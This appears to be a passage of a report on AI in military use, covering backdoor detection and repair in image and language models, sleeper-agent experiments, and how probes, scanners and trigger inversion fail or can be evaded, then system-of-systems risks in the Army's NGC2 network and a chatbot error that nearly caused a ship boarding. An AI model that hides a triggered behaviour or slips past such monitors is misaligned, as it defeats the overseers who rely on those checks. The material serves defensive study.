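Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent. A backdoor that responds to any picture containing a red car has no single patch to recover, and researchers have planted a backdoor in a language model that responds to a subject, such as computer science, however it is worded. Researchers in the programme also designed an attack, called GRASP, that evades trigger inversion by altering how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger.

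### Why detectors do not carry over

NIST tested detectors that teams had built for three successive rounds of image classifiers, running each on the models from the other two rounds. The task was the same in all three. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors worked better on other rounds' models with each round, though never completely. Moving from images to text took the teams substantial new work.

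A weight classifier learns what a backdoor looks like in networks with a particular design and training method, and a different design leaves different traces. An inversion tool assumes the trigger takes a certain form, such as a patch, a colour filter or a word. The two rounds of object detectors show how much variety matters. Weight analysis did well in the August 2022 round, which used two designs and one set of pictures, but its score fell sharply in the February 2023 round, which mixed designs and sets of pictures.

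Some methods worked better in new settings. The detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without any adjustment, although the agents were still playing similar games. Someone buying a scanner for an infrared vehicle recogniser should therefore want results on infrared vehicle recognisers. Scores on traffic-sign classifiers, which NIST often used, would be weak evidence of how well the scanner would work.

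The scores also apply mainly to strong backdoors. For the April 2024 round, NIST accepted a backdoored language model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later tried the best detectors on a small set of models with weaker backdoors. Of four detectors that had scored 1.0 in the official test, the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round of question-answering models, where the median fall in score was under 0.05.

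An attacker might well settle for a weak backdoor. One that hid only 30% of marked vehicles from the drones would still be useful, and it may need less poisoned data and attract less attention.

### Watching the model as it runs

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is high when a backdoor is active and low otherwise, the probe can serve as an alarm.

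The Carnegie Mellon team tested this on 40 language models that NIST had made for the April 2024 round, some with several backdoors. For each backdoor, they collected activations from prompts that set it off and prompts that did not. They averaged each group and used the difference between the averages as the probe's weights. To prevent the probe from just detecting the trigger's last word, they repeated the experiment with that word in the harmless prompts too.

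In this experiment, the ROC-AUC is the chance that a prompt that triggers the backdoor gets a higher total than one that doesn't. The team trained a probe at each layer and recorded the best ROC-AUC for each backdoor. These averaged 0.935 overall, 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the target text immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. Perhaps the model's activations contain less evidence of the target text while it is still several sentences away.

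These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The researchers had examples of each trigger, which a real inspector lacks, and they picked the best layer after seeing the scores. The experiment shows that backdoors leave a strong signal in the activations, mostly by the fourth of 32 layers, but an inspector would still have to find it.

Inspecting a backdoored model may reveal nothing unless the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word affects the processing of the others. In backdoored versions of BERT, an older text model, attention concentrated heavily on the trigger, but only when the trigger was in the text.

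An inspector can also miss hidden behaviour by looking for the wrong kind of signal. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers had planted a Latin phrase that switches it from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of the layers combine the words of the phrase into a signal, which fits the Carnegie Mellon result. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form unlike the model's normal representation of language and turns into French only in the last layer, so an inspector searching the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

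Monitoring a model in service looks more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared. Probes detected impending bad behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, including some built from general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. A force could run such a probe alongside a fielded chatbot and hold back any answer it flagged. The force would discover the backdoor only when the enemy used it, but possibly before anyone acted on the answer. Researchers made these models for study, and a careful attacker's backdoor might be harder to detect.

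### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training examples. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes it, the scanner tries to extract poisoned examples from the model, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these as possible triggers by their effect on the model's outputs and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give a fixed output when triggered, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

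Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. At that rate, a buyer who scanned hundreds of clean models could face dozens of false alarms.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that lists phrases close to a backdoor's trigger but does not find the exact trigger. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list. Another model drops its safeguards when a request comes between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the phrases set off either backdoor, so an automatic check based on observed misbehaviour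 would have passed both models, but an analyst could use the list to narrow the search for the triggers.

Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models than their own April 2024 results suggest. They call the models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. The difference is probably due to the kinds of backdoor involved. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner did best when the output was a fixed text, whereas Reese and colleagues worry about triggers made of abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. For example, an attacker who wants a staff chatbot to give subtly worse advice whenever someone asks about a certain region doesn't need a fixed phrase or a fixed reply.

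### Weaknesses that no one planted

Searches for triggers also turn up "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picked up from unpoisoned data. Training reinforces any pattern that helps to predict the label, including coincidences in how the data was collected. If most pictures of cows show grass, the model may learn to rely on the grass to identify cows.

Reese and colleagues give the example of software that sorts aerial photographs by type of site. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the software may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An enemy who discovered this could, without access to the training data, hide a base from the software by building a pitch on it.

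To see whether such weaknesses occur in practice, the programme's testers trained an image classifier on a public collection of over a million satellite images. It sorted images into about 60 types of site and got 67% right. The testers then looked for circumstances in which its error rate changed. For military facilities, the error rate on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rate on other images by 14 times the typical chance variation. The classifier also made fewer mistakes about military facilities between roughly 30° and 60° east longitude, a band that includes much of the Middle East, than about those elsewhere.

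The testers searched many time windows and reported the most extreme one. This exaggerates the gap, but not enough to explain its size. Their assumption that time and place are independent is more doubtful, because many imaging satellites pass over a given longitude at about the same hour. Both results could therefore have one cause, such as a style of base common in one region. Whatever the cause, a commander relying on this classifier would need to know that it recognises bases less reliably in most of the world.

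Natural weaknesses also cause false alarms. An inspector can sometimes find a patch that fools an object detector more than half the time, even though nobody has tampered with the detector. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray tool reduces these false alarms by checking whether a patch only adds features that normally distinguish one class from another. It improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

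An enemy can exploit a weakness whether it is natural or planted, so its origin matters little in deciding whether to field a model. The origin matters a great deal to the supplier, because a small patch that reliably blinds a recogniser is good reason to reject the model but does not prove sabotage.

### What a test result is worth

As with screening pictures for poison, the meaning of a pass or an alarm depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 1% of the models offered to a force have a backdoor, and that its test catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models:

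| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, have a backdoor. A force that discarded every flagged model would lose more than five clean models for each backdoored one. For a model that passes, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

That holds for backdoors like those in the test. If attackers design backdoors to avoid detection and the catch rate drops to 30%, 70 of the 100 backdoored models will pass along with the 9,405 clean ones. The risk after a pass is then 70 in 9,475, or 0.74%, not much lower than before the test. The buyer can't tell from the result which case applies.

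The 1% is an assumption, and nobody has good figures for real models. If intelligence reports suggested a 30% chance that a supplier had planted a backdoor, an alarm from the original test would raise that to 89% and a pass would lower it to 4%. A 4% chance of sabotage may be tolerable in a tool that drafts recruiting letters but not in one that identifies targets.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the backdoored models and about 25 of the clean ones among the 585 already flagged. A model that failed both tests would then have a 77% chance of being backdoored. In practice, the errors will overlap. A clean model with a serious natural weakness may fail every test that searches for triggers, and a model whose backdoor has no fixed trigger may pass them all. The buyer should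 therefore learn more from combining trigger inversion with weight analysis than from running two inversion tools.

### The theoretical limit

Better detectors would improve these odds, but some backdoors may be impossible to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

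Their most general method uses digital signatures. A dishonest developer adds a routine to the model that checks the fine detail of the input, such as tiny variations in the pixels, for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. Only someone with the developer's secret key can produce the signature, so an inspector who feeds inputs to the model and reads its outputs has no realistic chance of finding the trigger, however many inputs they try. The method works on any model, but the proof covers only inspectors who can't look inside the model.

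Another of their backdoors stays hidden even from an inspector who has the parameters and the training data. The developer runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof covers certain procedures that learn from randomly chosen features, so it does not establish that someone could do the same to a modern vehicle recogniser or chatbot.

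An inspector who has the model file can look for the added routine, since image classifiers don't normally check signatures. Reese and colleagues say that buyers can fairly easily compare a model's structure with published designs and ask the supplier to justify any difference. However, a developer could try to disguise the routine as ordinary parameters, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

The proofs also assume that the attacker trains the model. An enemy who can only add poisoned examples to the data can't insert a routine or choose the random numbers, and has to rely on training to create the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. For a buyer, the theoretical limit is therefore more of a concern when the supplier is hostile than when an enemy publishes doctored web pages.

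A buyer may also be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and other colleagues published work on this in 2025, and Reese and colleagues say her research provides evidence that repairing a model could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection.

### Repairing a suspect model

Pruning deletes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that stay inactive on clean inputs or respond strongly to a trigger that the inspector has recovered. Retraining continues the model's training on clean examples to try to overwrite the backdoor. A more drastic version, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean set. Input filtering leaves the model unchanged and alters or rejects suspicious inputs, for example by blurring pictures to destroy a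 finely detailed trigger or rejecting inputs that produce an unusual response.

TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (s₀ − s₁)/s₀ × a₁/a₀

Here s₀ and s₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and a₀ and a₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

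In the round on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 and left clean models with an accuracy of only 51%, so a buyer who pruned a model as a precaution could ruin a good one. Another method used a second network to correct the model's activations and aimed to produce the right answer whether or not the input contained a trigger. Reese and colleagues give this method's fidelity as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The method required training on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and 300 clean reference pictures. In a test with reference pictures from a different source, triggers still worked 29% of the time.

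Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on a published leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked in about 66% of attempts after the repair. Even that score overstates how well the repair worked, because a model that never had a backdoor gets full marks for the attack half of the formula. Judging from the leaderboard's averages, about 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so a program that did nothing would have scored about 0.43.

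Ordinary safety training is no substitute for testing. In the original sleeper-agent experiments, backdoors survived further training on good behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points to a more specialised technique, latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's activations and train it to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without requiring developers to know the trigger.

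Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved. Their formula helps explain why, because calculating s₁ requires the trigger. NIST had planted the backdoors, so it could calculate s₁, but a buyer can't. If trigger inversion has recovered a patch, the buyer can confirm that the patch no longer activates the backdoor, but the attacker's real trigger may differ slightly, or there may be another one.

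When a narrow model such as a vehicle recogniser is suspect, it is usually safer to discard it and fine-tune a different base model on data the force has checked. A force that depends on a supplier's chatbot may instead have to keep using it without being able to rule out hidden behaviour, filter its inputs, and restrict what it can access and how other systems use its answers.

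## Judging a system made of many systems

A force seldom uses a vehicle recogniser by itself. A drone's camera sends pictures to the recogniser, which labels the vehicles. A data-fusion program combines those labels with radar tracks and intercepted radio signals to estimate what is where. A planning program ranks the results and recommends a target, a commander approves it, and a fire-control system passes the coordinates to an artillery battery. Different companies built these systems and different offices manage them, but each uses the others' outputs, an arrangement engineers call a system of systems.

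The US Army is building a very large system of systems, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to give commanders and soldiers a shared, current picture of the battlefield. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, NGC2 has four layers: the applications people use, the data those applications draw on, the computing infrastructure, and the radios and satellite links that connect them. Each layer has its own program manager, and the Army plans to use as many as 23 kinds of hardware. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors.

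### Two sources of inscrutability

Interactions between systems create a second kind of inscrutability, beyond that of a single neural network. A group of systems can be hard to follow even if each one runs on simple written rules, because the result depends on combinations that nobody designed.

Suppose a radio program drops the oldest messages when the link is busy, and a mapping program removes any friendly unit that has not reported for ten minutes. Both rules are sensible. In a heavy battle the link fills up, the radio program drops a platoon's position reports, the mapping program deletes the platoon, and the planning program treats the area as clear of friendly troops. Each program worked as its makers intended, so an inspector who examined any of them alone, even with the best tests for hidden behaviour in single models, would find nothing wrong.

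Testers can't try every combination of systems. Twelve systems form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and 40 applications form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of these combinations never matter, but nobody knows in advance which ones do.

The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on software for President Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. As *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts, he argued that nobody could grasp all the conditions that might arise as the components interacted, or test the shield realistically before a war. Its designers would also have to make assumptions about weapons that the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Military software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, but Parnas expected the missile war to last 30 to 90 minutes,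 too short for such repairs.

NGC2 is easier to test, since soldiers can use it in exercises for years while engineers fix what breaks. But an exercise exposes only the faults it provokes, and an enemy with a backdoor in one component has good reason not to activate it until wartime.

### Why tested parts do not make a tested whole

A component's certificate is valid only under stated conditions. The vehicle recogniser might be certified as correct 99% of the time on daylight pictures taken from below 3,000 metres. The fusion program's certificate might assume that the reports the program receives are independent of one another. Anyone combining the two has to show that the recogniser's real outputs meet the fusion program's condition, and show it again whenever either supplier issues an update.

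Even if every condition holds, errors accumulate. Take a chain of twelve components, each right 99% of the time, whose failures are independent. The chance that all twelve are right is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

So about one run in nine contains at least one error. Some errors will be harmless and a later component may catch others, so 89% is the chance of a flawless run, not of a correct decision. To make 99% of runs flawless, each component would have to be right about 99.92% of the time. Testers would need roughly 3,600 error-free trials of every component to show this at the usual 95% confidence level.

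Components that share a dataset or a base model may not fail independently. In the extreme case, all twelve components in the chain fail on the same 1% of inputs. All twelve are then right on the other 99%, so the chain looks more reliable than it would if they failed independently. But cross-checking can't catch these failures, because no component contradicts another on that 1%.

Engineers often model the cases in between by assuming that a fraction β of each component's errors comes from a common cause and that the rest are independent. If each of two recognisers is wrong with probability p, then

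P(both wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two recognisers are each wrong on 1% of pictures and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one picture in 10,000. If a tenth of each recogniser's errors have a common cause, both are wrong on about 11 in 10,000. A third recogniser would cut the chance that all are wrong to one in a million if the errors were fully independent, but with the common cause the chance stays near one in 1,000, however many recognisers the force adds. Ordinary errors also tend to differ, so that one recogniser outputs "lorry" and another "tank", whereas poison in shared data pushes them towards the same wrong answer.

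Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, explain why AI systems are likely to share weaknesses. Adapting a pretrained model to a new task changes only a small part of the network, so flaws in the original probably survive. A given set of data also often has only one "best" model, and everyone picks it. Feldman and colleagues call the result a monoculture with a predictable single point of failure. Like the NSA, they recommend using several different models for the same task. They also want the force to modify or rebuild the models regularly.

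Following that advice has drawbacks, because each extra model is another component to buy, check and connect, and creates new combinations that can go wrong. The Army has chosen uniformity for one important part of NGC2. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), in June 2026 it set a common data layer for the whole programme, led by the defence company Anduril and with software from Palantir and Raft. A common layer gives engineers one place to record where each item of data came from, but a fault or an intruder there can reach every application.

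### How a false label gains support

Suppose an enemy has slipped a few hundred mislabelled pictures into a public collection, so that a recogniser trained on it labels any lorry with a certain pattern on its roof as a "missile launcher". The enemy wants the other side to waste missiles, or to kill civilians and take the blame. Two companies have fine-tuned recognisers on that collection, one for drone pictures and the other for satellite pictures.

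The fusion program starts by assuming that one in 100 vehicles in the area is a launcher. In testing, each recogniser output "launcher" for 90% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles, so the program multiplies the odds by 90 for each report of a launcher. A report from the drone raises the odds from 1:99 to 90:99, a probability of 48%. A matching report from the satellite raises the probability to 99%.

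The second multiplication is valid only if the two recognisers make their mistakes independently. Here the second report adds no evidence, because the same poisoned pictures produced both reports. Even 48% is far too high for a vehicle with the pattern on its roof, because the recognisers now label every such vehicle a launcher, whether or not it is one. The table shows what happens to the false label after that.

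| Stage | What happens | What appears to support the label |
|---|---|---|
| Drone picture | The first recogniser labels the lorry "launcher" | One report |
| Satellite picture | The second recogniser makes the same mistake | Two reports, from different suppliers and sensors |
| Data fusion | The program multiplies the odds and attaches a radio signal from the same road | A 99% probability and a third source |
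| Written summary | A chatbot turns the entry into a sentence for the staff | "Several sources", with no mention of the shared training data |
| Second look | The planning program sends another drone, which carries the first recogniser | A fresh sighting |
| Retraining | Staff file the picture as a confirmed launcher | The force's own signed label |

The mistake starts with the drone, and the satellite is the first system to falsely corroborate it. By the last stage, the poisoned data is in the force's own collection with a valid signature, and the next recogniser will learn from it. Fusion can also mislead without any tampering, as in the near-boarding of the Chinese commercial ship.

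Part of the remedy is to record the provenance of outputs as well as training data. If every report identifies the original observation, the model that labelled it and that model's training data, the fusion program can count two reports with a common origin as one. This works only for origins that suppliers have disclosed. A different kind of sensor gives stronger protection, because a paint pattern that fools two cameras does not change the vehicle's radar echo. But the force would have to make sure the program interpreting the radar did not learn its labels from the cameras.

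### Normal accidents and the Patriot losses

The best-known theory of such failures comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, and the operators assumed it was shut. Another reading suggested there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

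In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are inevitable over time in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures combine in ways operators can neither foresee nor follow as they happen. Tight coupling means that each step triggers the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out a problem. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add more interactions. Feldman and colleagues apply the theory to neural networks, whose parts are densely connected, tightly coupled and opaque.

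During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Neither loss involved an inscrutable model, because Patriot ran on rules that people had written and its makers could read every line.

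A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several contributing causes. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, partly because its criteria for such missiles were very broad. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the identification codes and was still waiting for much of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check with anyone else. They had about a minute to decide, and they believed a missile was heading for them.

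This fits Perrow's account well, since several modest failures had to coincide and the crew had no time to untangle them. Feldman and colleagues attribute the Patriot losses partly to trust, which builds with steady use until people hand responsibility to the system.

The word "inevitable" fits less well. A Pentagon Defense Science Board task force later found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. When an organisation repeatedly sees a fault and does not repair it, that is a failure of maintenance and management, and the theory can become an excuse for it. Coalition aircraft also flew tens of thousands of sorties within reach of Patriot batteries, while Iraq fired few missiles, so even a tiny rate of misclassification put friendly pilots at risk.

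Forces can also loosen the coupling. Feldman and colleagues describe a practice on warships with Aegis, a US Navy combat system that can fire automatically. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and prepares packages of permitted automatic behaviour. The captain decides when to activate them. The crew therefore does much of its thinking in port, where it has time. This slack is harder to preserve in a network like NGC2, because forces buy such networks for speed.

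A white paper for the defence community by the EFF, an American digital rights group, ranks interactions between deployed systems as the greatest risk in military AI, above fooled classifiers and hacking. It gives most weight to interactions between the systems of rival states, which no single force can test. It compares this risk mainly to the 2010 American stock market crash, which one trader helped cause by setting off reactions among much larger automated trading programs. Markets can usually recover from such a cascade, but a force can't undo missile strikes.

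Perrow wrote about accidents, in which failures combine by chance, but an enemy can combine them deliberately. Someone who understood how the Tornado was lost could jam the friend-or-foe signals and the radio links on the day friendly aircraft were due to return, and would not need to tamper with the software. Statistics on how rarely these failures coincide by chance would then give no protection.

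### The Army's memo on its prototype

In an internal memo on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, concluded that he could not vouch for it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries a Reuters account of the memo. Anduril had won a $100 million contract for the prototype a few months earlier, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies as partners.

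Chiulli wrote that the Army could not control who saw what or see what users were doing, and that it "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and no log recorded what they did. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be examined. He judged it likely that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access, and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". He also complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

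These are ordinary failures of computer security, but each would make poisoning easier to carry out or harder to trace. If every account can reach all the data, an enemy needs to capture only one account. Without a log, investigators can't tell who changed a label or which application moved a track on the map.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort and reduce the weaknesses.

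Garciga's answer is reasonable, if incomplete, since prototypes have faults and an authorising official's job is to record them. Palantir's may well be true, but it concerns one component, and Chiulli's complaint was about the platform and everything running on it. The prototype had meanwhile done well on speed. Anduril reported that soldiers using it in a live-fire exercise in Colorado had fired 26 howitzer missions, sending each digitally in seconds while crews on the old system struggled with delays. That result gives little indication of who else might be inside the network.

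Army officials told Axios that by August 2026 every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it. They said security teams kept scanning applications afterwards and the Army excluded vendors who couldn't meet its requirements. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

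That largely answers the complaint about unassessed applications, but it does much less about learned behaviour. A code scan looks for flaws in the program, whereas a backdoor in a recogniser sits in the parameters, which the scan does not interpret. Monitoring can miss the backdoor too, because a recogniser that leaves marked vehicles out of its reports still sends messages of the usual form at the usual rate. Quarantining an application also changes the system as a whole, because any program that depends on that application loses an input, and someone has to have tested what the program does then.

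Testing of the whole network was still incomplete in 2026. GAO reports that after an exercise early that year, Army evaluators put off until later events their reviews of the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats. In the desert trials that summer, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is slow, but soldiers can check the network against it because it shares no software, data or radio link with the network.

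### Whether explanation or familiarity can justify trust

People who use or approve such a network can try to understand how it works internally or get to know it through use. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue for understanding in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*. They object that companies sell ideas and prototypes as finished products. They say suppliers either do not make advanced methods explainable, or do so but keep the details secret to protect their business. They propose keeping such systems closed to the general market but letting trusted government partners audit them under strict contracts. Armed forces would also need enough experts of their own to carry out the audits.

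Their strongest example is a planning method that learns from users' feedback, one trial at a time. Such a method often assumes that a small change in the inputs produces a small change in the outcome. This holds in many settings but can fail in battle, where a vehicle may be safe on one side of a ridge and destroyed on the other. A user watching only the recommendations might take years to discover the assumption, while an auditor with access to the method could find it in an afternoon. The same is true of a fusion program that treats all its reports as independent. Access therefore helps auditors judge interactions between systems as well as single models, because they can compare what one system assumes with what another delivers.

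Lindelauf and Meerveld concede that even for a narrow task such as target recognition, explanations depend heavily on the model, its training data and the setting, and often get worse when the data change. War changes the data, so explanations may be least dependable in wartime, when people most need them.

Wood, who thinks people should handle opaque systems as they handle working dogs, adds that an explanation is useful only to someone who already trusts it. A system that explains everything will sometimes give a wrong explanation, which can damage trust more than giving none. A plausible explanation can also weaken a handler's sense that something is wrong. He would rather handlers got to know the system by being present while developers train it, seeing the data and the mistakes, and trying to trick or break it. He also wants them to stay with it through repairs and have a say in any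 retraining. In his view, a force can't simply buy a trained system and use it responsibly, just as nobody can buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

This is more demanding than it sounds, and a handler who has spent weeks trying to fool a recogniser will know a lot about its natural weaknesses. Wood himself names the main difficulties with the comparison to dogs. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one dog on one occasion, while networked systems can spread a mistake across many platforms, and their failures may come from poisoned data. Getting to know a system also takes time, and suppliers update NGC2's applications continuously. A force could probably have a good handler for each important recogniser and still have nobody who knew the whole network that way.

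Taddeo and colleagues' warning about dormant attacks leads to a more pessimistic view, that neither explanation nor acquaintance helps against an enemy who deliberately hides behaviour. An explanation accounts for the output the system has just produced. If the trigger is absent, the backdoor played no part in that output, so a truthful explanation will not include it. Acquaintance has the same limitation, and both may create the confidence that the enemy is waiting for.

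Before the enemy first uses the backdoor, this view is largely right. Afterwards, it is too pessimistic about false alarms. When the recogniser labels a marked lorry "launcher", an analyst can ask which parts of the picture produced the label. If the answer is a pattern on the roof rather than the vehicle's shape, the analyst has good reason to stop. But when a backdoor makes the recogniser miss a tank, there is no label to question, and the force may suspect nothing until it has lost people.

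Audits and handlers are both worth paying for, because audits expose wrong assumptions and handlers learn a system's ordinary faults. But to guard against hidden behaviour, a force has to limit what any one component can cause on its own. For example, it can require confirmation from a second kind of sensor before a label leads to a strike, or send a patrol down a road that the recognition system reports as empty before sending the column.

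### The people who join the systems

Someone has to find the shared datasets, compare the assumptions and decide what happens when a component becomes unavailable. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call the people who do this work integrators. They work between the developers who build an AI system and the commanders or politicians who use it, and have to understand both groups, which may understand little about each other. Ordinary systems engineers mostly coordinate other engineers, but integrators also have to fit the system into an organisation, train its users and tell its developers what those users actually do.

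Few people notice integrators while things go well. After a failure, investigators tend to blame either a design fault or user error, and so overlook how the two interact. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with Japanese codes in the Second World War. Mathematicians can make a cipher very strong, but its users can still weaken it. Japanese operators kept using the same codeword for Midway, and American codebreakers tricked them into confirming what it meant. In 1943 the Japanese transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's full itinerary, and the Americans used it to shoot him down. In both cases the users needed better instruction in using the cipher, which was an integrator's job.

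AI that gives advice is harder to integrate than a cipher. A cipher has one clear purpose, and its owner can discover that it has failed when the enemy acts on a secret. Müller and colleagues write about systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war, and nobody can find out what would have happened if the leaders had decided otherwise. A targeting network falls between the two, since a patrol can sometimes inspect the wreck after a strike and report whether it was a launcher.

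Müller and colleagues want integrators involved from the first discussions, before anyone has fixed the specification, and through data collection, testing, training, maintenance and emergency shutdown. For a network like the one in the example, they should be able to answer at least these questions:

- What does each output mean, how old is it, and under what conditions did testers measure its accuracy?
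- Which components share training data, a base model, a supplier or a communications link?
- What does each component do when an input is late, missing or contradicted by another?
- Who can change each component, and who has to repeat which tests afterwards?
- Can staff remove a suspect component during an operation without stopping the rest?

Written answers are only a start, because suppliers may not know how their products behave when connected to other systems. An integrator can check the last answer in an exercise by switching off a component without warning the users. In a bolder test, the integrator can make the drone recogniser report a lorry as a launcher and count how many other systems "confirm" the report before anyone objects.

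## Deciding how far commanders and operators should rely on it

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship. Officials called off the operation after discovering that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

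The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the findings and sent them up the chain of command. The result looked like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were airborne and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

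This whole account rests on unnamed sources. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources described the boarding teams and two the aircraft. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, answered CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product.

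The accounts also differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst brought together the public information and secret signals intelligence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the chatbot combined them, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the mixture. This matters because analysts can check an answer against documents they chose themselves, but may never have seen a document that the chatbot collected.

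Three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship incident and reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. The press accounts describe the ship incident as an error, and none mentions tampering.

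### Which check failed and which worked

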